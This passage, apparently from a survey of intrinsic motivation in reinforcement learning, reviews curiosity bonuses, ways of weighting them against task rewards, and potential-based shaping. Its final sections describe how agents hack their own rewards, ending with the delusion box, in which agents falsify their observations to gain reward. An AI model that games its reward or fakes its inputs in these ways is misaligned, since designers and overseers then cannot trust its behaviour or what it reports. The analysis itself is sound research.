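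In ordinary *Pong*, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximizing bounces instead of points. Winning a point probably has the same drawback as dying, because it replaces an unpredictable rally with a familiar restart. When curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies kept getting longer until they reached a limit of the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions.

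### Curiosity against points

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) published figures in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* that let us compare curiosity with training on the game score. They trained PPO agents on three Atari games for 100 million frames each and averaged the score per step over all of training.

| Game | Random play | ICM's reward only | RND's reward only | Game score only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
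| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.2163 | 0.0003 |

In *Breakout*, agents that never saw the score earned more points than the one trained on it. In *Seaquest*, where points are easy to find, curiosity-driven agents scored about the same as random play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent trained on the score did no better than random play because it almost never found a reward, while the agent with RND's bonus found some. These results come from single agents, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge* are large.

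Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in some games because game designers, like architects and gardeners, arrange things to guide people who follow their curiosity. Looking for new sights then also earns points. If they are right, the Atari results are evidence about how games are designed as much as about curiosity.

The explanation fits cases where the actions that earn points differ from those that lead to new sights. Curious *Pong* agents prolonged the rally. In the alarm environment, which researchers designed to test exploration, not for entertainment, the policies that maximized a count bonus, surprisal or empowerment all skipped the one informative action. But these are only a few cases, and no study here compares many designed worlds with many undesigned ones.

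Curiosity is more likely to make an agent good at a task if the agent sees more that is new when it succeeds than when it fails. In *Super Mario Bros.*, success opens new scenery and failure leads back to the start. For a robot stacking plates, the reverse may be true. Another plate on the pile looks much like the last one, while a dropped plate shatters into a pattern that the robot's model has never seen, and the world doesn't reset afterwards as the game does. The finding that curious agents avoid dying in games is therefore not a reason to expect curious robots to avoid breaking things.

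### Playing with skulls

Curious agents in games avoid dying, but they still approach hazards. The clearest example comes from RND agents trained on the curiosity bonus and the task reward together. Once such an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often played with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

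Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations may stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This is consistent with a recording of one episode, in which the bonus spiked when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, picked up an object or lost a life.

Ostrovski and colleagues report that agents with their PixelCNN bonus seem to "never stop exploring". Runs of the same agent made progress at very different times during training, unlike runs of plain DQN. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent kept returning to the far side of a room with a torch, although there was nothing to gain by it.

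The design of the bonus partly explains this. PixelCNN keeps learning at a constant rate and gives more weight to recent images, so it always predicts slightly less well after a change of room. The researchers shrink the prediction gain in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ training steps, but the bonus is roughly the square root of the result, so training 100 times longer divides the bonus by only about three for the same prediction gain.

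### How different bonuses change exploration

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. The four were a count bonus, ICM, DIAYN and a maximum entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. The DIAYN agent trained without the task reward for 25 million frames, then on the task reward alone for 15 million. The other three bonuses were added to the task reward throughout training, so their results show how agents behave when curiosity and a task reward are combined.

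When the agent saw the grid as a short list of symbols, the count bonus worked best. It spread visits most evenly, and the agent's choices soon became less random as the counts rose and the bonus shrank. ICM also covered the grid well, but more slowly. The maximum entropy bonus made some agents wander unnecessarily or stay in one region, since it rewards varied actions even when they don't lead anywhere new.

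DIAYN rewards agents for visiting places that are easy to tell apart, so its agents concentrated on corners and similar spots. In an empty room, they first reached the goal after about 13,000 frames on average, slightly sooner than PPO agents trained on the task reward alone. But without a task reward, the DIAYN agents had no incentive to return to the goal. They took 327,000 frames to reach it three times, compared with 28,000 for PPO, and their results varied greatly between runs.

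The skills didn't help later either. After the switch to the task reward, the agents needed another million frames on average to find the goal in the empty room, compared with 15,000 for an agent that started from scratch. In a world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, DIAYN never reached the goal during its 25 million frames without a task reward. But it found the goal first in a maze of four similar rooms.

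The ranking changed when the agents saw images of the same worlds. The count bonus now relied on a hash, a short code that should be the same for similar images, and performed poorly in most worlds. The maximum entropy bonus held up slightly better, probably because it doesn't depend on recognizing what the agent has seen. Kayal and colleagues reused their settings from the symbolic version, so retuning might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one method of each type, with five runs per setting.

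### Do curious agents behave like people?

Matusch and colleagues wanted to know which objectives go with humanlike play. They shrank every game image to 8 × 8 pixels with four shades of grey. Their measure of human similarity was the number of different images that both the agent and human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen. They compared this with the score and with three intrinsic objectives, which they calculated from each agent's recorded experience. Across 26 pairings of an agent with an environment (the three Atari games and *Minecraft*), the correlations were as follows:

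| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input entropy (variety of images seen) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |

Variety and information gain predicted how closely an agent's play resembled a human's better than the score did, and empowerment predicted it about as well as the score. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained only on the score overlapped with human players half as much as random play did.

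The correlations between variety and human similarity are weaker evidence than they look. One agent in each environment did nothing, so it had almost no variety and almost no resemblance to people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlation calculated from the published values is 0.83 with that agent included, but only 0.05 without it. The correlation without it is still about 0.8 in *Breakout* and 0.6 in *Seaquest*, though these figures are rough because there were only six agents per game. The overlap never exceeded 3.5%, partly because the human recordings were much shorter. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the players had received, and someone told to get a high score may not explore much.

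*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that controlled the instructions. Adults and children played Crafter, a simple game in the style of *Minecraft*, for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score or being told what the game was about. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps, each with one of two intrinsic rewards or a task reward based on the game's achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools.

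Adults did better than both types of intrinsically motivated agent on every measure, including the share of achievements unlocked and the share of the map visited. Agents with the task reward also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, and they matched the adults in achievements per episode. Crafter is a designed game too, so good design alone doesn't make curiosity as useful as a task reward. The adults already knew what trees and pickaxes are for, an advantage that no reward supplies.

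Agents trained with APT, an intrinsic reward for visiting varied states, had less varied experience than the other trained agents. Rewarding a quantity doesn't guarantee that an agent will achieve much of it, which is a good reason to measure behaviour instead of inferring it from the reward formula.

The human players who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not consistently higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. The researchers propose that novelty may be the better signal early in exploration and control the better one later, but they didn't train an agent that way.

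Some of this pattern may come from how it was measured. The description of a state includes the player's inventory, so making a new tool automatically creates new states. Entropy tends to rise with the number of states visited, and the empowerment figure is a sum over states. Information gain is an average per action, so adding states doesn't automatically raise it. The correlations therefore can't show that people try to maximize entropy or empowerment.

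Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, make a more basic objection to the comparison. They study specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, such as how a stain in a detective story got onto the wall. A curious person acts to get that answer, and stops being curious about it once they have it or something else distracts them. People also seek out the feeling, for instance by buying another mystery novel, and over time develop lasting preferences for certain kinds of question. Ady and colleagues argue that existing methods wouldn't produce this whole range of behaviour.

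The main difficulty is that people become curious in one situation and satisfy their curiosity in another. A reader who has finished a good book goes back to the bookshop rather than rereading the last page. An ordinary learning algorithm that gets its reward on the last page learns to return there, and it stops only when the reward has faded. The agent that kept visiting the torch room behaved in much the same way.

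This objection counts against treating a high game score, or an overlap with the images people see, as evidence of humanlike curiosity. The scores themselves are the same whatever led the agent to earn them. The psychology is less settled than the list of properties suggests, and Ady and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have checked whether curiosity ends when it is satisfied. Their agent showed recognizably curious behaviour with just three of the properties, but only in a simple grid world.

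Rewarding prediction error does not favor the particular information an agent needs. If a maintenance robot needs to know which of several valves is leaking, it gets no more reward for finding out than for making any other equally surprising observation.

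## Combining an intrinsic reward with a task reward

A task reward $r_e$ for finding the leaking valve gives the robot a reason to look for it. The robot then maximizes $r_e + \beta r_i$, where $r_i$ is the intrinsic bonus. The best policy for that sum can still differ from the best policy for the task, depending on the weight $\beta$ and on how the bonus changes over time.

### When a bonus outweighs the task

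With $\gamma = 0.99$, the task reward at the end of the hallway is worth 0.904 at the start. Suppose a nearby room gives a bonus of 1 for every step the agent stays there. If we ignore the walk to the room, staying forever is worth $100\beta$, which is better than collecting the task reward when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.009. At $\gamma = 0.999$, staying forever is worth $1{,}000\beta$, and the threshold drops to about 0.001.

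A bonus that fades interferes less with the task. Suppose instead that the bonus is $1/\sqrt n$ on the agent's $n$th step in the room. One more step there earns $\beta/\sqrt n$ but delays the task reward by a step, which reduces its value by 1% of 0.904. The agent should leave once $\beta/\sqrt n$ is smaller than that reduction.

| Weight $\beta$ | Constant bonus | Fading bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
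| 0.005 | Goes straight to the task | Goes straight to the task |
| 0.1 | Never leaves the room | Leaves after 122 steps |
| 1 | Never leaves the room | Leaves after about 12,200 steps |

The delay grows with the square of $\beta$, so a weight ten times larger delays the agent by a hundred times as many steps. This delay occurs only once if the count carries over between episodes, but it recurs in every episode if the count resets, as with an episodic bonus.

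### Putting both rewards on one scale

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the sizes of the two rewards. RND divides its bonus by the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, so the discounted sum of bonuses has a standard deviation of about 1. Burda and colleagues also clip the task reward to between −1 and 1, then weight it by 2 and the bonus by 1. This is equivalent to $\beta = 0.5$, which would be very large for a bonus of 1 per step but is moderate after this normalization.

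Clipping the task reward can change the best policy, because rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 both become 1. To avoid this, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided the scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* by 1,000 instead. The agent did significantly worse without scaling.

Normalization can also stop a bonus from fading. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) takes ICM's prediction errors in each batch of experience, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. If every error fell by a factor of 100, the bonuses would be almost unchanged. Anyone relying on a bonus to fade should therefore check it after normalization.

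### Value heads, discounts and the end of an episode

A value head is an output of the agent's network that estimates a return. Because the total return is the sum of the task return and the intrinsic return, an agent can estimate each with a separate head and add the estimates. The designer can then discount the two rewards differently and end the two returns at different times.

Intrinsic returns can continue past the end of a game, as in Alice's case, but task returns should normally stop there. Otherwise, an agent that can earn a reward of 1 ten steps from the start could collect it, lose on purpose, and repeat. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from repeating this is 9.5, compared with 0.90 for collecting the reward once.

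Burda and colleagues tested these choices on *Montezuma's Revenge*:

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value heads | Two or one, with both returns stopping at game over | One head did slightly better |
| Intrinsic returns | Continuing past game over or stopping there | Continuing found more rooms, but scores were similar |
| Task discount | 0.999 or 0.99 | 0.999 scored much higher |
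| Intrinsic discount | 0.999 or 0.99, with a task discount of 0.999 | 0.999 did worse |

They had expected two heads to help even when both returns followed the same rules, because each head gives the network something extra to learn from. The result suggests using two heads only when the returns need different treatment.

A higher task discount probably helps because rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart. A task reward 500 steps away is worth 0.61 of its value at $\gamma = 0.999$, but only 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It is less clear why a higher intrinsic discount hurts, since agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms with 0.999 than with 0.99. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because when the researchers reran their best setting with ten new random seeds, its performance differed greatly from the original average of five.

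The speed at which the bonus fades can also be tuned. If RND's predictor learns faster than the policy, the bonus disappears before the policy can learn from it. Burda and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on a quarter of the experience when they used 128 copies of the game, and on about 3% when they used 1,024. This kept the predictor's batches the same size while the policy learned from larger ones.

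### Fixed and decaying weights

Most agents use a fixed weight, which the designer finds by trial and error. The RND experiments did not compare different weights. When Forbes and colleagues halved RND's bonus in one version of their own method, the agent learned faster, so the usual setting is probably too high for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Decaying the weight on the intrinsic reward lets the agent explore early and concentrate on the task later. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method from 2022, lowers the weight to zero in equal steps. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the optimal policy for its training reward is also optimal for the task.

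Forbes and colleagues applied PIES to RND, reducing the bonus's weight to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and did not recover in the second half. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep earning task rewards it had already found. A slower decay might have worked better, but it would have left less time to train on the task reward alone.

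### Weights that the agent learns

Nguyen and Nguyen let the weight depend on the agent's situation. Their method, ACWI, uses the reward

$$r = r_e + 0.001\,\beta(s)\,r_i$$

where a small network computes $\beta(s)$, between 0.1 and 2, from the state $s$. Before each policy update, the network adjusts its weights to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus, $\beta(s)\,r_i$, and the task return that followed. A penalty keeps the weights close to 1 when the correlation gives little guidance.

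Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. They report that ACWI learned faster and more steadily on the four tasks that involve doors, keys or objects. On two of these, the learned weights ended up near the minimum, so the network had in effect learned a decaying schedule.

ACWI had no clear advantage in a large empty room. Most early episodes there earned no task reward, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and the weights stayed near 1. The method can therefore help only agents that already earn the task reward now and then. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because states close to the goal precede high returns whether or not curiosity helped the agent get there. The network may therefore raise the bonus where the agent least needs it.

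Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched for whole schedules of reward weights. The agent received the full task reward plus three weighted signals, which rewarded novelty, being close to the goal, and any action that changed its position, direction or what it carried. Fifteen numbers described how the three weights changed during training. Four evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best candidates found so far, each searched for the schedule that led to the best performance on the task.

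The table shows mean task returns over ten training runs for the two algorithms that did best on one of the tasks and for two simpler alternatives.

| Weights | Key and door in one small grid | Key and door across three rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Equal and constant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The agents that scored zero probably did so because the intrinsic bonus outweighed the task reward. Two of the three signals never fade, and the paper multiplies all three by 0.003, so an agent that keeps moving beside the goal collects nearly 0.006 per step if each weight is 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this adds up to a discounted return of nearly 0.6, which the agent gives up by finishing the task. The search allowed weights of about 10, which would raise that return to nearly 6, while the task reward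 is at most 1. In the three-room task, the L-SHADE schedule gave the signals more weight than the CMA-ES schedule did, and seven of the ten L-SHADE agents scored zero.

The gains are small for the computing time required. L-SHADE's lead in the first task is about one and a half standard errors, and CMA-ES's lead in the second is well within the spread between runs. Each search could use up to 180 complete training runs, with 12 candidates in each of 15 generations. In the second task, no generation improved on the best initial candidate. The same computing time could be used to try many fixed weights.

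### Potential-based shaping

Another approach is to choose a bonus that can't change which policy is best. The need for this was clear by 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent rode in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress without reaching the goal.

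Ng, Harada and Russell found the remedy in 1999. They gave every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and made the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 1 at one point on the bicycle's route and 2 at another, closer to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, riding from the first to the second earns 0.98 and riding back earns −1.01. After discounting, each round trip loses 0.02.

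The proof that this bonus is harmless takes one line of algebra. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, since it is in that state before it acts. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing. If episodes end, the agent can influence the final state, so the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

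The drive difference $D(H_t) - \gamma D(H_{t+1})$ has this form, with $\Phi = -D$. Adding it to a task reward therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal, and if it is the agent's only reward, every policy is equally good.

Shaping can still speed up learning because it gives feedback before the first task reward arrives. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that it has the same effect as starting the agent with better value estimates. However, the designer has to supply a potential that contains useful information about the task.

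### Why ordinary bonuses break the conditions

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so it isn't a fixed function of the current state and the next one. This alone is not fatal. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that any sequence of bonuses $F_t$ can take the right form. If $U_t$ is the discounted sum of the bonuses from step $t$ onwards, then

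$$F_t = U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$$

which is a difference of potentials with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. The trouble is that $-\Phi_0$ is now $U_0$, the total bonus for the episode, and this depends on everything the agent does. An agent that explores more gets more, so the bonus can change the ranking of policies.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then subtracts all of it:

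$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ offsets the discounting of the amount subtracted at the last step, so the episode's bonuses add up to zero. PBIM provably preserves the task's optimal policies if episodes end and each bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. ICM and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment does not. The calculation adds almost no computation.

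Since most bonuses are positive, subtracting them at the end of an episode may teach the agent that the places it reaches late are bad. A second version of PBIM avoids this by subtracting the average bonus at every step, so that the expected correction at the end is zero.

The researchers tested both versions in a MiniGrid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to a position in the current episode. The table gives the average number of steps trained agents took.

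| Weight and $\gamma$ | Task reward only | Plain bonus | PBIM | PBIM with average subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 36.4 |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | Failed | 60.5 | Failed | 51.8 |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | Failed | 62.0 | Failed | 51.2 |

In the two harder settings, the agent could not learn the task without a bonus, but with the plain bonus it took about ten unnecessary steps per episode. PBIM with the average subtracted removed most of those steps, while the other version failed even though it has the same guarantee.

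A more serious problem appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 given at the start of a 4,500-step episode requires a final penalty of about $4 \times 10^{19}$. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of roughly that size in their 2025 experiments. The agent's policy collapsed almost immediately into standing still, and it never scored a point. They ran each version in full only once, but the size of the rewards leaves little doubt that they caused the collapse.

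Subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay keeps the penalties small. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that every valid scheme of this kind, including PBIM, is equivalent to a potential-based bonus. The best delay tested on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a single step, which cancels each bonus almost as soon as the agent receives it. Even with that delay, the agent scored significantly lower than with plain RND.

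### Correcting only harmful bonuses

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would make an action look better or worse than the task justifies. The agent keeps separate estimates of its task return, $V_E$, and its intrinsic return, $V_I$. It also estimates $Q_E$, the task return it would get by taking a particular action now and following its policy afterwards. ADOPS then compares the action's bonus with

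$$(V_E - Q_E) + V_I(s) - \gamma V_I(s')$$

If $Q_E$ is below $V_E$, the action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour, and the bonus must stay just below this value. Otherwise, the bonus must be at least this value.

Suppose $V_E = 0.90$ and $V_I = 0.50$, and that looking at the screen would delay the task reward by a step, so $Q_E = 0.89$. If $V_I$ stays the same, the limit is $0.01 + 0.50 - 0.495 = 0.015$, and a bonus of 1 shrinks to slightly less than 0.015. An action with $Q_E = 0.90$ would keep its whole bonus. Before the agent finds its first task reward, accurate task estimates would be zero for every action, so the limit would not apply and the agent could explore freely.

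ADOPS doesn't need episodes and works with any bonus, so it could be used with empowerment. Its guarantee assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that could clearly be improved by changing one action in one state. Early in training, the estimates are poor, so a good action that looks bad for the task loses its bonus before the agent has tried it enough. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction during training.

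On *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPES ended with a higher average score than plain RND ($p = 0.038$, 20 runs of each). All three versions tested beat PIES and the methods that take the bonus back. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because it comes from one game and the paper makes many comparisons.

### Making the task a constraint

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), from *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), adjusts the relative weight of the intrinsic reward by comparing a policy trained on both rewards with one trained on the task reward alone. It constrains the first policy to do at least as well at the task as the second. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and both learn from it.

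A multiplier $\alpha$ enforces the constraint. The policy trained on both rewards effectively maximizes $(1+\alpha)\,r_e + r_i$, which is equivalent to weighting the bonus by $\beta = 1/(1+\alpha)$. If the bonus distracts that policy from the task, $\alpha$ rises and $\beta$ falls. With the constant bonus in the hallway, $\alpha$ would have to reach about 110 before the agent left the room.

EIPO adjusts the weight according to results, but it requires a second policy and a more complicated training procedure. Forbes and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to keep the task's best policies. How demanding the constraint is depends on how well the policy trained on the task alone performs. While that policy earns nothing, any amount of exploration satisfies the constraint, which is useful early in training. But if that policy gets stuck at a low score, the constraint remains easy to satisfy.

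### Why a preserved optimum may never be found

Guarantees that a bonus preserves the best policy compare policies as if the agent already knew the return of each one. They don't cover which experience the agent collects or how well its network learns from it. For example, a bonus of zero preserves the best policy, but PPO with no bonus never reached the goal of the nine-room maze.

The two can conflict in PBIM. Its bonus influences behaviour only until the agent learns to expect the deduction at the end of the episode. An agent with accurate value estimates would ignore the bonus from the start and explore no more than it would without one. In the easiest MiniGrid setting, agents took 1.67 million steps to learn the task with PBIM and 1.46 million with the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with PBIM can learn to disregard the bonus before it has solved the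 task.

A bonus that changes the best policy may still produce a better agent. Plain RND is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, yet on *Montezuma's Revenge* it outscored every earlier method with that guarantee, though its lead over PIES narrowly missed statistical significance. When an agent is far from the best policy, finding more rewards can matter more than removing a distortion that would affect it only near that policy.

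A designer can also use separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. In Never Give Up, the policies share what they learn, so the curious ones can find rewards for the task policy, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus then affects which experience the agent collects but not the task policy's objective. This requires a learner that can use experience from other policies, and the task policy may still do badly in situations that the curious policies rarely visited.

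## How agents exploit their own intrinsic reward

Keeping the task policy separate protects the task from the bonus, but it doesn't make the exploring policy explore well. An agent hacks a reward when it earns a lot of it without doing what the designer wanted the reward to encourage. An agent watching a noisy TV hacks its curiosity reward by exploiting randomness. Agents can also hack an intrinsic reward in a fully predictable world, by arranging the world so that the reward stays high, or by altering their own models or sensor readings. The agent doesn't have to intend any of this, because the learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

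### Arranging the world

The SMiRL agents, for example, exploited their surroundings in this way when they at first learned to end their games early in *Doom* and *Tetris*. Their rewards were correct according to the formula, but the researchers had wanted the agents to survive.

Other cases come from calculating the best policy for a reward, without training an agent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines a reward for the variety of states visited, measured by their entropy over many runs. In a world with three states, one action would reveal an unknown fact about how the world works. Under every optimal policy, the agent instead goes to a random state and stays there. The reward is high because the state differs between runs, even though the agent visits few states in each run.

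Belikov gives an example in which an agent earns a reward for control without controlling anything. A dealer turns over cards one at a time and leaves them in a pile. A robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. The waves have no effect, but the pile shows which way the robot waved each time. Empowerment over several steps depends on how well an inverse model can recover the actions from the final state, so with ten cards and both colours equally likely the robot earns

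$$\log_2 1 - \log_2 2^{-10} = 10 \text{ bits.}$$

The second term is the probability of that sequence of waves before the robot has seen any cards. If the designer instead uses the probability of each wave after the robot has seen the card, which is 1, the reward drops to zero. Even with this correction, the robot still gets the full reward for ten random marks in a notebook.

### Trivial skills

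DIAYN rewards skills for being distinguishable, regardless of how far apart they end. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and observes its own position. It can divide the circle into slices, one for each skill, and take a tiny step into the right slice. The discriminator can then identify every skill, so moving further earns no extra reward, and adding skills only makes the slices thinner.

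With 64 skills, the maximum intrinsic reward is 6 bits, and the agent can earn it by using 64 positions that the discriminator can tell apart. If its position sensor is accurate to a centimetre, a square 8 cm wide is enough. A robot with arms could also earn the maximum by waving them in 64 distinguishable patterns while staying in place.

The same reward can discourage useful variety. A robot can get a spoon into a mug by placing it there or by scooping it up with the mug. Both methods end in the same state, so the discriminator can't identify the skill from that state, and the agent has a reason to avoid one of the methods. Belikov suggests splitting the skill number into two parts and having the discriminator predict one part from early states and the other from the final state. Skills that share the second part must then reach nearly the same final state by recognizably different routes.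 Those routes could still differ trivially, so he also suggests adding a reward for novelty.

The evidence that trained agents learn trivial skills is indirect. In experiments by Kayal and colleagues, the skills that DIAYN agents learned did not help them with a later task in an empty room. Trivial skills would explain this result, but starting from any policy poorly suited to the task could also have slowed the agents.

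### Forgetting makes old places pay again

Suppose 21 rooms form a ring and an agent can walk to an adjacent room at each step. Entering a new room gives a bonus of 1. The agent's novelty model gradually loses information about past visits, so the bonus for a room grows back while the agent is elsewhere and returns to 1 after 20 steps away. An agent that keeps walking in one direction spends 20 steps in the other rooms before it returns to any given room, so it receives the full bonus forever.

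| How the bonus behaves | Bonus per step on the first lap | Bonus per step on the 100th lap | Return at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each room pays once | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$th visit | 1 | 0.1 | 57 |
| Recovers fully after 20 steps away | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The forgetful agent has also lost its reason to explore. Suppose a door leads from the ring to rooms the agent has never seen, and opening it takes one step that earns no bonus. The new rooms and the ring both give a bonus of 1 per step, so the agent never makes up for the bonus it missed while opening the door. In a ring of 11 rooms, it would be away from each room for only 10 steps. If the bonus grows back at a steady rate, touring this smaller ring would earn 0.5 per step, and a few new rooms would make up for the missed bonus.

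Neural networks can forget in this way because they use the same weights to make predictions for every room. Training a predictor on one part of the world may increase its errors elsewhere, which increases the agent's reward for going back. With an episodic bonus, the forgetting is intentional, since the record of visited states is cleared between episodes.

The PixelCNN agent that kept returning to a torch in *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an example of forgetting, but it could also have returned because the bonus there faded slowly, without ever recovering. To identify forgetting, a builder would have to see the bonus for a place rise while the agent was away. Training the predictor on a mixture of old and new observations should reduce forgetting, and exact visit counts avoid it.

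### Spoiling a model in order to repair it

Rewarding learning progress can protect an agent from noise, but it also gives the agent a reason to make its model worse. If the error on a transition rises again while the agent is somewhere else, the agent loses nothing for the rise and gets paid for repairing it. For any one transition,

$$\text{total reward} = \text{first error} - \text{last error} + \text{all increases in between.}$$

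In the lamp room there were no increases, so the total could not exceed the first error.

A simple example has two adjacent rooms, each with a lamp that is always on in room A and always off in room B. The agent's model can't tell the rooms apart, so it uses a single number $p$ to predict the brightness of either lamp. Each time the agent sees a lamp, it moves $p$ halfway to that lamp's actual brightness. If the agent starts from $p = ½$ and stays in room A, its squared error falls from ¼ to zero, and the total reward is ¼.

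If the agent alternates between the rooms instead, $p$ settles into a cycle. In room A, it rises from ⅓ on arrival to ⅔ on departure, so the squared error falls from 4/9 to 1/9. In room B, $p$ moves back from ⅔ to ⅓, and the error falls by the same amount. Every step then gives a reward of ⅓, for a return of about 33 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Nothing in this world is random, and a model that received the current room as input would soon learn to predict everything. A real network would usually have that input, so the interference would be weaker. These figures are also calculated, not observed in a trained agent.

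Penalizing the agent when the model's prediction error increases would remove the incentive to let the model forget transitions and relearn them. The full objective behind Curiosity-Critic includes this penalty, but the reward that the agent receives depends only on the current transition, so the agent can be rewarded again for a transition that the model has forgotten.

An agent with exact beliefs doesn't have this weakness. If it never forgets and starts with a finite number of bits of uncertainty, the total information it can expect to gain is at most that number of bits, whatever actions it takes.

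An agent can also exploit the network that estimates its reward. Belikov discusses estimating control with a contrastive network, which learns to pick the true future state from a set that also contains false alternatives. In a strategy game, the true future may be the agent's own base a few seconds later, with the same five workers, while the alternatives may come from other parts of the map. The network can then pick the true future without any information about what the agent did, so the agent earns a high reward for "control" wherever the future is easy to recognize. The alternatives should instead be states that other actions would have led to from the same starting point. A world model can generate these states.

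### The delusion box

The most direct exploit is to falsify the observations from which the agent computes its reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, an imaginary device between the world and the agent's sensors. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box, which can replace the true observation with anything.

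Ring and Orseau consider idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Each gives some prior probability to every computable world and discards the worlds that contradict its experience. The agents differ in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Shows itself the highest reward |
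| Goal-seeking | Reaching certain observations soon | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The share of possible worlds it has ruled out | Mostly leaves it alone |

The agents don't need to be sure that the box exists before they try to use it. If honest behaviour would earn the reward-seeking agent an average of $\bar r$ per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, it tries the box once its confidence that the box exists passes $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner. For $\bar r = 0.5$ this is 67%. For the goal-seeking agent, the value of a goal halves with each step of delay. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to try it.

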